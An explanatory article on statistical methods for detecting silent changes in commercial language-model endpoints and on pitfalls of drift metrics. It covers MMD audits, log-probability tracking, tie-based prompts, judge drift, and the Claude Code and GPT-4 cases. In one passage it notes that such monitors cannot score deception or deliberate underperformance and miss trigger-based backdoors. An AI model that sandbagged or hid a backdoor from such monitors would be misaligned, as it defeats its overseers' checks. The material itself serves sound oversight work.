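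Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It requires a kernel, a function $k$ that scores how alike two answers to the same prompt are. The kernel that worked best in their trials counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, expressed here as a share of all positions. With $y, y'$ for two reference answers and $z, z'$ for two endpoint answers,

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)],$$

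where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. If nothing has changed, the three averages are equal and the result is zero, apart from sampling noise. Suppose that two reference answers match at 10% of positions on average, two endpoint answers at 13%, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer at 10%. The MMD is then $0.10 + 0.13 - 0.20 = 0.03$, because the endpoint's answers have become more uniform.

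A permutation test shows whether an MMD of 0.03 could be due to chance. The customer pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups, recomputes the MMD, and repeats this a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give an MMD of 0.03 or more, the two original sets probably come from different distributions.

The kernel determines which changes the MMD can detect. If the kernel equals 1 when both answers pass a test program and 0 otherwise, the MMD is the squared difference between the two pass rates. A fall in the pass rate from 56% to 53% gives 0.0009, and any change that doesn't affect the pass rate gives zero. A kernel that equals 1 only for identical answers can in principle detect every change, but long answers rarely repeat word for word, so it detects almost nothing with few samples.

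Matching by position is a compromise that can also miss changes, because the resulting MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position. For example, a model might answer "adult 500 mg" half the time and "child 100 mg" the other half. After an update, it might answer "adult 100 mg" half the time and "child 500 mg" the other half. The update has swapped the doses, but the MMD is zero because each token appears as often at each position as before.

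In practice, most modifications disturb those frequencies. Gao and colleagues gave language models 25 snippets of Wikipedia to continue and collected, on average, ten 50-token answers to each. They used these to try to distinguish the original models from versions that they had quantized (stored at lower numerical precision, which saves money) or watermarked (nudged towards certain tokens so that the provider can recognise its own text). The median power was 77.4%, but it was much lower for the mildest quantization, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) was detectable more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when those examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

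The researchers then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, counting an endpoint as deviant only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. Eleven did, including all of Perplexity's. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights (0.03) as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. No audit cost more than a dollar. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, and one of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded that company. The paper discloses this and adds that Together AI did not see the results before publication.

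Passing such an audit is weaker evidence than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and finds that one seller's "GPT-5" differs measurably from the official one on mathematics and science questions. It cautions that a pass covers only the prompts in the sample and does not certify that the service is faithful to the official model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitoring service that repeats a similar test, using a measure called energy distance, and accumulates evidence over successive rounds. It reports large differences in stability both between providers of nominally the same model and within single providers.

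### The probabilities behind one token

Whole answers are expensive to collect, and they are noisy because the software draws each token at random. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) avoid both problems in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* by reading the probabilities directly. They send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and record the log probabilities (natural logarithms of the probabilities) that the API returns for the most likely tokens, regardless of which token the model picks. Fine-tuning and most other modifications alter weights throughout a model, so they also shift the probabilities after "x", whatever their purpose.

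These numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, since servers process requests in batches and the other requests in a batch affect the rounding. The method therefore averages over $N$ requests from each of two periods. If $\bar a_i$ is the average log probability of token $i$ in the earlier period, $\bar a'_i$ the average in the later one, and $n$ the number of different tokens in the two lists, the statistic is

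$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\bar a_i - \bar a'_i|.$$

Suppose three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.70, −1.20 and −3.00 at first and −0.75, −1.10 and −3.30 later. The absolute differences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, so their mean, $S$, is 0.15. A permutation test shows whether that exceeds the usual fluctuation. APIs return only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so when a token drops off the list, the method assigns it the lowest log-probability still listed.

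Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change a metric can detect. It contains 58 altered versions of a model, produced by four methods: ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA fine-tuning (which trains only a small set of added weights), deleting weights, and adding random noise to the weights. With each method, the changes range from minute to severe. For example, the fine-tuned versions were trained for between 1 and 512 steps, with one conversation per step.

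The researchers applied TinyChange to five open models with up to 8 billion weights and compared their method with Model Equality Testing and with repeated scoring on 100 algebra questions. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that comparing the original model with an altered version gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself. Random guessing would score 0.5.

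| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of a year's hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The thousandfold saving the paper claims is therefore real at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The advantage in accuracy over the algebra questions is less certain, because the intervals overlap. Fourteen cents a year also pays for only one request an hour, so a test that compares ten requests with ten others needs ten hours of new readings.

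The method detects a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation, but the size of a step depends on the kind of training. In the smallest of the five models, one ordinary step moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one LoRA step, and it took about 256 LoRA steps to move them as far as one ordinary step. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning.

The same researchers then followed 189 public endpoints at ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of these were in models with openly published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. The researchers found no suspected changes in nineteen OpenAI endpoints.

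These 37 cases are suspected changes. The researchers asked four providers about earlier cases. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. At least one case looks harmless because the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, which suggests a superficial edit to the tokenizer (the program that converts text to tokens and back).

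The count probably also misses many small changes. To avoid false alarms, the researchers compared adjacent windows of 24 requests and counted a change only when $S$ exceeded 1.0 and was 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A value of 1.0 means the typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7. One step of fine-tuning would almost certainly produce a much smaller change, so the field results do not have the sensitivity shown in the laboratory.

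The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. Of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, only 164 returned them. Providers can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it set a 16-token minimum for its GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter. A change that affects only later parts of an answer, such as a setting that makes the model stop sooner, may leave the first token's probabilities unchanged.

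### Prompts on which two tokens tie

A customer who receives only text can still detect small changes in a model's probabilities by using prompts for which two possible next tokens are almost exactly equally likely. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call these prompts border inputs in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. Their method, B3IT, finds a few border inputs and then tracks how often each token appears.

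A little arithmetic explains why a tie is so revealing. Before a model produces probabilities it computes a raw score, or logit, for each token. If tokens A and B are far ahead of the rest, $g$ is the difference between their logits and $T$ is the temperature, the software picks A with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}.$$

Now let a small update to the weights raise $g$ by 0.05.

| Prompt | Temperature | Share of A before | Share of A after |
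|---|---|---|---|
| Tied ($g = 0$) | 1 | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| Tied ($g = 0$) | 0.01 | 50.0% | 99.3% |
| Not tied ($g = 2$) | 1 | 88.1% | 88.6% |
| Not tied ($g = 2$) | 0.01 | 100% | 100% |

Detecting the shift with 80% power would take about 12,500 answers to the tied prompt at temperature 1, but only a few at 0.01. On the prompt without a tie, a low temperature makes the shift undetectable, because the model answers A every time both before and after it.

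Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For two tokens, it says that the squared ratio of signal to noise in one answer is

$$\frac{\delta^2\, p(1-p)}{T^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the shift in $g$. With a tie, $p(1-p)$ stays at one quarter, so the ratio grows without limit as $T$ falls towards zero. Without a tie, $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially and takes the whole ratio to zero with it.

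Ties between logits are easy to find in practice, although exact ties should never occur in theory because logits can take any value. Computers round the logits, and fluctuations caused by batching tip near-ties one way or the other. B3IT sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer, called border inputs. In the laboratory trial on nine open models, between 0.5% and 6% of 20,000 prompts qualified. Among 131 commercial endpoints, 76% yielded at least one border input from 2,000 prompts without any extra computing for reasoning. A border input for one model is usually useless for another, so each endpoint needs its own search.

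B3IT sends each of five border inputs to the model three times and compares the answer frequencies with those from 50 earlier answers to the same input. If each input is evenly split between two answers, its three answers will match by chance a quarter of the time, but this will happen for all five inputs in only about one round in a thousand. After the shift in the example, it would happen in about 90% of rounds.

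On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, and 0.87 when detecting a single step of fine-tuning. Model Equality Testing, which also works from text alone, scored 0.61 at a comparable cost, even at temperature zero, and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The claim that B3IT costs a thirtieth as much is based on this comparison. B3IT costs about the same per test as log-probability tracking. Its listed price is about fifteen times higher because the $2.20 buys a complete test every hour, whereas the 14 cents for log-probability tracking buys one request.

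B3IT monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, made on 29 January, when the company redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different, larger model. This is better confirmation than log-probability tracking has, but replacing one model with another is the easiest kind of change to detect.

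The alarm rule was better suited to detecting a replaced model than a subtle update. It required the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in token frequency, to cross 0.5 and stay there for four days. If a prompt's outputs were split evenly between two tokens and then all shifted to one of them, the distance would be exactly 0.5, so a subtle update could easily fail to trigger the alarm. If a new model always returned a third token instead, the distance would be 1.0.

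Models that reason before answering are harder to monitor with B3IT, which needs the first token the model produces. Two of the endpoints in the trial hid their reasoning, so that token was unavailable.

### Testing one behaviour, with a tolerance

None of these methods distinguishes an update that makes a chatbot abusive from one that makes it use slightly more semicolons. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for changes in a specific behaviour. The operator supplies a program that scores each answer from 0 to 1 for that behaviour, such as toxicity. The test looks for a change in the distribution of scores, and the operator decides how large a change to tolerate. It needs only the model's text, as long as the operator can query the old version or has kept its answers.

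The test is a bet of the kind that gives anytime-valid tests their guarantee. For each prompt, the baseline model's answer earns a mark $b$ and the current model's answer a mark $b'$. A small neural network $\phi$, trained on the earlier prompts only, tries to find a function of the marks that comes out higher for the baseline. The gambler's money is then multiplied by

$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}},$$

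and, as before, the alarm comes at 20 units.

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ reduces the return on every bet. Suppose the network has found a difference that, without a tolerance, would let the money grow by 1% per prompt. The money would then reach 20 units after about 300 prompts. With $\varepsilon = 0.0038$ it would take about 490 prompts, and with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it would never reach 20 units.

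Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B) to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each during fine-tuning. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

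Values of $\varepsilon$ are hard to interpret directly, so they chose one from an example. They measured how far toxicity scores shift when only Llama 3's sampling settings change, got 0.0038, and treated any shift up to that size as acceptable. All five versions of Llama 3 that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks exceeded this limit in every test of 4,000 prompts. The most toxic of the five, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, had drifted further than a version that someone else had deliberately "uncensored". An operator who checked only the tasks in the training data would have missed this drift.

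A second trial used translation into Spanish and French. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised Llama 3's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, from 0.168 to 0.177, and the trial used this difference as its tolerance. Against Aya-23, a multilingual model that translates better and scores 0.297, the test raised an alarm in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts. The test checks for any difference in scores, including improvements, so the operator has to find out whether the change is welcome.

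The method is only as good as its scoring program, and researchers have no reliable way to score deception or deliberate underperformance. It also isn't designed to find a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, because ordinary prompts will almost never contain the trigger.

### Distances between text embeddings

Text embeddings capture meaning whatever the subject, but an embedding has hundreds or thousands of components and the metric is one number, so embeddings may not remove the need for a scoring program.

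An early approach divides the embedding space into regions. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) clusters the baseline embeddings with k-means, which groups nearby points around a set number of centres. It then assigns each new text to the nearest centre and compares the share of texts in each cluster with the baseline share. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two sets of shares from their midpoint. Adding clusters made the metric more sensitive up to about six to ten clusters, after which little changed. Sensitivity also depended on the embedding model, and Word2Vec, an older one, responded poorly to drift on all three datasets tested.

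Suppose a chatbot's baseline traffic is split equally among questions about bills, technical faults and self-harm. The divergence from baseline is 0.014 whether questions about bills or questions about self-harm grow to half of the traffic, if the other two topics shrink to a quarter each.

Gupta and colleagues encountered this problem in a real deployment that tracked search queries on an online design platform. The daily value rose in the fifth week and stayed up. The reason was not clear from the value alone, but the cluster shares behind it showed that one cluster, of gibberish and non-English queries, accounted for most of the rise. The cause was a change in how the platform's software handled such queries.

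Other metrics measure distance directly, without clusters, but with the same loss. For example, a bank's chatbot might give answers whose embeddings have only two components, the first for formality and the second for how strongly the answer urges the customer to invest. (Components of real embeddings don't have such clear meanings.) Four prompts produce baseline answers at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the average is (0, 0). The bank considers any answer above 1.2 on the second component unacceptable.

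| Change | New average | Distance from old average | Unacceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers 0.5 more formal | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 of 4 |
| All answers 0.5 less formal | (−0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 of 4 |
| All answers 0.5 pushier | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 of 4 |
| All answers twice as far from the centre | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 of 4 |
| The whole cloud turned by 90 degrees | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 of 4 |

A reading of 0.5 fits a change of tone and a breach of the bank's rules equally well. A time series of such readings does not help, because different changes can produce the same reading. If one update makes the answers more formal and the next replaces that formality with pushiness, the metric stays at 0.5 throughout, although the average answer has moved by 0.71 between the two updates. In an embedding with 1,536 components, such as that of one of OpenAI's models, a distance fixes one quantity and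 leaves 1,535 free.

An MMD whose kernel depends on the distance between two embeddings would detect the doubled spread, which the distance between averages misses, but it would still be one number without a direction. Unless the operator compares answers prompt by prompt, as Gao and colleagues do, it would also give zero for the turned cloud, because each of the four points lands where another was. The simplest way to recover the direction is to store the average vector along with the distance, so the operator can see which way the average moved and check the component that matters.

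The direction of a shift matters particularly when another program reads the vectors. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) considers safety classifiers that work on a language model's internal embeddings. These classifiers are usually built on the assumption that the embeddings stay the same when the model changes. The paper treats random noise, a shift in one direction and a rotation as distinct kinds of drift. In the bank example, a shift to the right would not affect a classifier with its limit at 1.2, but an equal shift upwards would.

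*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) also uses internal vectors, so its method suits those who host a model themselves. It compares how the vectors are arranged relative to each other, ignoring where they lie. For a set of prompts, Raju computes the distance between every pair of vectors, ranks the pairs from closest to furthest, and does the same for the later model. Drift is 1 minus the correlation between the two rankings. If the same prompts are still each other's nearest neighbours, drift is close to zero.

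Across 23 pairs of models before and after instruction training (which turns a text predictor into an assistant), this measure averaged 25.1%, against 12.9% for CKA, the most common measure of similarity between representations. The two measures use different scales, so these averages don't support Raju's claim of nearly double the sensitivity. A fair comparison is how well each measure separates altered models from intact ones. On that test, the AUCs were 0.990 for Raju's measure, 0.987 for CKA and 0.988 for Procrustes distance, which measures the difference that remains after rotating one cloud to fit the other as closely as possible.

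Raju's explanation for the advantage is also doubtful. Raju attributes it to the fact that rotations do not affect CKA. But rotating the whole cloud also preserves the angles between vectors, which determine the pairwise distances. The drift measure based on those distances would therefore be zero for the rotated cloud in the table.

The results on false alarms are more useful. Among slightly altered models that had lost less than 1% accuracy, Procrustes distance raised an alarm in 44% of cases and the other two measures in 7.3%, according to the paper's text, though one of its figures gives 38.7% and 6.5%. Raju also reports "earlier warning" than CKA in 19 of 26 models. "Earlier" means at a lower level of artificial noise (0.123 against 0.136 on average), so the result concerns sensitivity and doesn't show that an alarm came earlier in time or before the onset. None of the experiments followed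 a deployed model.

### Sensitive to what?

On the coding prompts in their audit, Gao and colleagues compared changes in the text with changes in quality. MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. In several cases the MMD was large but the accuracies were nearly equal, often because both versions failed almost every task, with one writing plausible but incorrect code and the other producing strings of exclamation marks.

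The gap is wider for more sensitive metrics, because they respond to changes too small to matter. A model after one step of fine-tuning on one conversation is practically the same model. In Raju's tests, storing weights as 8-bit numbers moved the geometry by 0.74% with a negligible loss of accuracy. A system prompt that includes today's date could shift the log probabilities every midnight. If a provider made its servers fully deterministic, most customers would welcome the change, but it would presumably set off B3IT, because border inputs at temperature zero depend partly on the servers' fluctuations.

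These detections are statistically correct because the distribution did change, but to the engineer on call they are false alarms. The 5% limit on false alarms does not protect against them.

Small readings don't prove safety either. Nicholson, who measures drift by wording, points out that harmless paraphrase inflates such metrics, while an answer's meaning can change even when its wording barely does. The swapped doses are an extreme case. A tolerance like Richter's ties the alarm to something the operator cares about, but it requires hundreds or thousands of scored answers per behaviour and covers only the behaviours that somebody thought to score.

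Chauvin and colleagues suggest using the cheap metric to decide when to run the expensive one. For an endpoint that changes about once a year, this requires fewer tasks. The operator with 50 coding tasks a day runs 18,250 a year, while two batches of 4,320, less than half that total, are enough to detect a 3-point fall. The operator can also run the second batch as soon as the cheap metric detects a change. The saving disappears if the provider changes something every week. The letter "x", like any fixed prompt, also misses shifts in what customers ask.

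## When the metric and the behaviour disagree

An average can stay flat while the behaviour behind it changes, or move when the system hasn't changed. Collecting more data won't fix either problem, because neither comes from noise.

### Cancelling changes and changing users

Take an invented support chatbot that handles 600 English and 400 Spanish conversations a day and resolves 80% of them in each language. After an update it resolves 84% of the English conversations and 74% of the Spanish ones. The overall rate is

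$$0.6 \times 84 + 0.4 \times 74 = 80.0,$$

the same as before. English speakers have 24 fewer failures a day and Spanish speakers have 24 more.

A shift in users can move the average of an unchanged system, as it did for the chatbot that received more medical questions. It can also outweigh a real improvement. Suppose a chatbot resolves 90% of simple questions and 60% of hard ones, and the share of simple questions falls from 70% to 50%. Without any update, the overall rate drops from 81% to 75%. If an update raises both rates by two points over the same period, the overall rate still drops from 81% to 77%, an example of Simpson's paradox.

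An operator who records the groups separately can split the change in the metric $M$ into two parts:

$$\Delta M = \sum_g \bar w_g\, \Delta r_g + \sum_g \bar r_g\, \Delta w_g.$$

Here $r_g$ is the success rate in group $g$, $w_g$ is the group's share of traffic, $\Delta$ means the change, and a bar means the average of the values before and after. In the last example, the first sum is +2 points (better service) and the second is −6 points (harder questions). For the bilingual chatbot, both sums are zero, and the problem is visible only in the separate terms, which are +2.4 for English and −2.4 for Spanish. The operator can calculate those terms only if it recorded the language.

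### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic had this difficulty with Claude Code. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Customers who used the models through the API were unaffected, so the difference that mattered was whether a customer used the API, which few people would have thought to record.

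| Change | In force | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, for users who kept the default |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

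Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. Anthropic lowered the default to medium because long thinking sometimes made the interface look frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, so in this case the metrics did detect the loss, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. It added notices about the setting, but most people stayed on medium, and after more complaints it reversed the change.

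The bug is a better example of a blind spot. When a user returned to a session after an hour, the software was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, to make resuming faster and cheaper. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them changed how the product displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

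The length limit was a prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing. It did not remove lines of the prompt one at a time and run a broader set of evaluations until the investigation. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the limit.

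The complaints seemed inconsistent because the number of faults changed over time. Two faults overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, and there were none between 10 and 16 April. Early in March, Anthropic could not easily distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

A single daily pass rate on fixed coding tasks would not have reliably detected any of the three changes. If the operator had sent the tasks through the API, the rate would have stayed flat, which is correct for API customers but useless for everyone else. If the operator had run 50 tasks a day through the public version of Claude Code at its default settings, there would have been 1,700 results while the lower effort was in force. With an exactly known baseline, that is enough to detect a fall of about 3.4 points, so a "slight" loss might or might not have shown. The length limit was in force for only four days,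 or 200 tasks, and detecting a 3-point fall takes about 2,150. The bug would not have shown at any sample size, because it affected tasks that users left and came back to, and a benchmark runs each task without a break.

A pass rate also doesn't show the cause of a change. Measures of how the model approaches its tasks can be more informative. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had moved from researching first towards editing first, with shallower reasoning. Those symptoms fit the faults Anthropic identified, though its postmortem does not confirm everything in her audit.

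### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A metric can also change more than the behaviour does. In the best-known case, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which have long since been replaced. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of its answers that ran as delivered and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse.

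The programming result was mostly due to formatting. The June version put quotation marks around its code, which a chat window uses to display it neatly but which cause an error in a Python interpreter. When the researchers stripped everything that was not code, the success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The same answers therefore show either a 42-point fall or an 18-point rise, depending on one line of processing. Both figures are valid, because software that ran the raw answers was broken in June even though a programmer who copied the code by hand got better help than in March.

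Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that the first version of the original paper's prime-number test used only primes, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime and the June version almost always called them composite. In their view, both versions were guessing and only the guess had changed. They distinguish capability (what a model can do) from behaviour (what it does in response to a given prompt), and saw evidence of a change only in behaviour.

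Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites to balance the test, on which the March version scored 84.0% and the June version 51.1%. Giving the same answer every time would score 50%, so the June result fits the critique that the model always answered "composite", but the March result is too high for a model that always answered "prime". The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95% of composites have such a factor. The March version could apparently recognise an even number or a multiple of five.

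So GPT-4 did get worse at this task as posed, and by more than the critique acknowledged. The most likely reason is that it stopped following the prompt's instruction to think step by step. In March, that instruction raised its accuracy by 24 points. In June, GPT-4 skipped the steps, its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4, and the instruction no longer improved its accuracy.

The same study contains a real case of cancellation. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. If every changed answer moved between right and wrong, 8.2% became wrong and 4.0% became right. Some of the change is random. When the researchers ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey, 2.8% of the March version's answers differed between runs, as did 7.0% of the June version's.

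Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it is very hard to say in general whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse.

### Watching the inputs while the answers are late

Monitoring the inputs, as operators do when correct answers come late, can completely miss a drop in performance. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, trained a classifier on a survey of technology workers to predict who had sought treatment for a mental-health condition. They then built a simulator of the survey and, over 20 steps, halved the strength of the link between "my condition interferes with my work" and seeking treatment. The answers kept the same distribution and only their relation to the outcome changed, which is pure concept drift. The classifier's precision, the share of people it flagged who had sought treatment, fell from 0.78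 to below 0.70.

No input monitor gave a reliable alarm. One checked whether the answers still varied together in the usual way, and it never fired. Another computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence for each of the 22 inputs and raised an alarm when the largest exceeded 0.1. It fired at 14 of 21 readings, but the simulation leaves the inputs unchanged by design, so those alarms were sampling noise. They were frequent because the monitor used the largest of 22 divergences.

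Monitoring precision directly works only once the labels (the true outcomes) arrive. Lafrance and colleagues assumed 300 cases a day and an alarm when precision dropped by more than five points. With immediate labels the alarm came at step 6, about ten days in, and with labels a week late it came at step 10. With labels a month or a year late, it did not come during the simulation, which covered only about 33 days. With the one-month delay, it would have come about a week after the simulation ended. A label delay adds directly to the detection delay, and at 300 cases a day, an extra month means 9,000 more decisions by a degraded classifier. The classifier was a small program working on survey tables, but a language model whose advice takes months to prove right or wrong has the same problem.

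When the inputs do change, the size of the change is a poor predictor of the harm. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used real queries that people had sent to OpenAI's models. They fine-tuned small open models on prompts from one period, user group or region, and tested them on prompts from another. They used GPT-4o to compare each answer with one from a model trained on the same kind of prompt as the test. The study covers 192 shifts and 81 models. It measures the similarity between the old and new prompts with MAUVE, which is based on text embeddings and is near 1 for matching collections (random samples of the queries scored 0.96).

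| Shift | Similarity of prompts | Comparisons lost to the rival | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different user group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Different region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The paper's headline figure, a 73% average loss, is the average of the third column. It is the share of comparisons lost, not a 73% drop in accuracy. The comparison over time is also a milder test by design, because that rival's training data also included the earlier months, while the other rivals trained on separate data.

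Even so, user groups and regions can be compared with each other, and the similarity score fails badly on that comparison. The score is 0.61 for user groups and 0.05 for regions, yet the losses are almost identical. An operator who ignored a new user group because its prompts looked fairly familiar would have made a mistake.

### When the grader drifts

Many metrics depend on a judge, a second language model that marks the answers. If the judge changes, the metric moves even though the system is the same. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges mark 2,377 school essays and compared older judges with their successors. All five version changes shifted the average mark, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Checking that a judge agrees with people does not rule out such a shift, because the usual statistic is a correlation, which stays the same if every mark rises or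 falls by the same amount. For the essays marked on the 1,000-point scale, the judges' correlations with human marks all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks differed by as much as 219 points.

A new judge can also fail to tell answers apart. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes replacing Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as a reviewer of proposals. The new version gave 93% of them the same score, and 59% of the top-ranked selection changed. The average of such scores will be steady but will contain almost no information.

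The standard remedy is an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people have already scored and that the current judge rescores periodically. The answers and the human scores never change, so any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge. Suppose the average score on live traffic falls from 0.80 to 0.72 while the judge's average on the anchors falls from 0.75 to 0.68. The judge has become stricter by 0.07, so only 0.01 of the 0.08 fall on live traffic is due to the system. This subtraction assumes that the judge became stricter by the same amount on anchors and live answers, which is more plausible if the two are similar.

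Anchors must reveal a changed judge before the ordinary alarm misleads an operator. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a method that runs one anytime-valid test on the live scores and another on the anchors. The method attributes drift to the judge if the anchor test fires first, or within a set waiting period after the live-score test. Li simulated streams of 1,200 answers in which the judge became harsher after the 300th. With 200 anchors, and one re-marked for every five live answers, the method correctly attributed the drift to the judge in all 60 runs on a collection of chatbot answers. With 50 anchors, and one re-marked for every twenty live answers, it wrongly attributed the drift to the system in 48 of the 60. Using too few anchors and re-marking them too rarely can therefore make an operator falsely confident that the product is at fault.

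In a more realistic trial, Li instructed the same judge to mark more strictly. With a waiting period of 300 answers, the rule reported a change in the judge in 110 of 120 runs. The system had also got worse in half of those runs, but the rule reports only the judge in such cases because scores from a changed judge can't be trusted. The operator has to repair the judge and then test the system again. The arrangement costs about two thirds as much as having the expensive judge mark every answer. Small anchor sets can be enough to detect large shifts. For four of Sunkavalli's five version changes, 20 essays were enough, though the smallest change would have needed about 100.

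Anchors don't catch every problem, because a judge can become less accurate without changing. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean that a fixed judge's marks stop matching people's because the conversations it marks have changed. Its marks on the old anchors stay perfect, so people have to keep marking some recent answers to notice the drift.

### Tuning to the number

A metric also becomes less reliable once a team uses it to choose between versions. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. Selection alone is enough to cause the problem. Suppose a team tests 20 system prompts, each with a true pass rate of 56%, on 50 random tasks per prompt. The scores have a standard deviation of 7 points, so the best of the 20 will be about 69% on average. If the team adopts that prompt and uses 69% as its baseline,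 later scores will average about 13 points lower even though the system hasn't changed.

The problem is more serious when an easy way to improve the metric harms something else. A word limit is the most direct way to make answers shorter, and reducing reasoning is the most direct way to make them faster. Anthropic did both for good reasons and wasn't trying to game any metric, but anyone tracking only length or waiting time would have recorded an improvement. Keeping some tests out of every release decision protects against the selection effect, but it protects against harm to other qualities only if those tests measure them.

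### What the remedies cost

Fixed prompts are the easiest way to keep changes in the mix of users from affecting the metric, and they don't add false alarms. But they miss new users and unusual sessions, and values from before and after the prompts are replaced aren't comparable unless the operator runs the old and new sets side by side for a while.

Slicing, or computing the metric separately for each group, addresses cancellation and dilution. Suppose a fault affects one session in ten and lowers the success rate in those sessions from 56% to 36%. The overall rate falls by only two points, and detecting that drop takes about 4,840 sessions with an exactly known baseline. Within the affected slice, 48 sessions are enough, or about 480 in total. In Li's simulation, a pooled monitor never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, at any of three sampling rates, but a monitor that tested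 each topic separately did.

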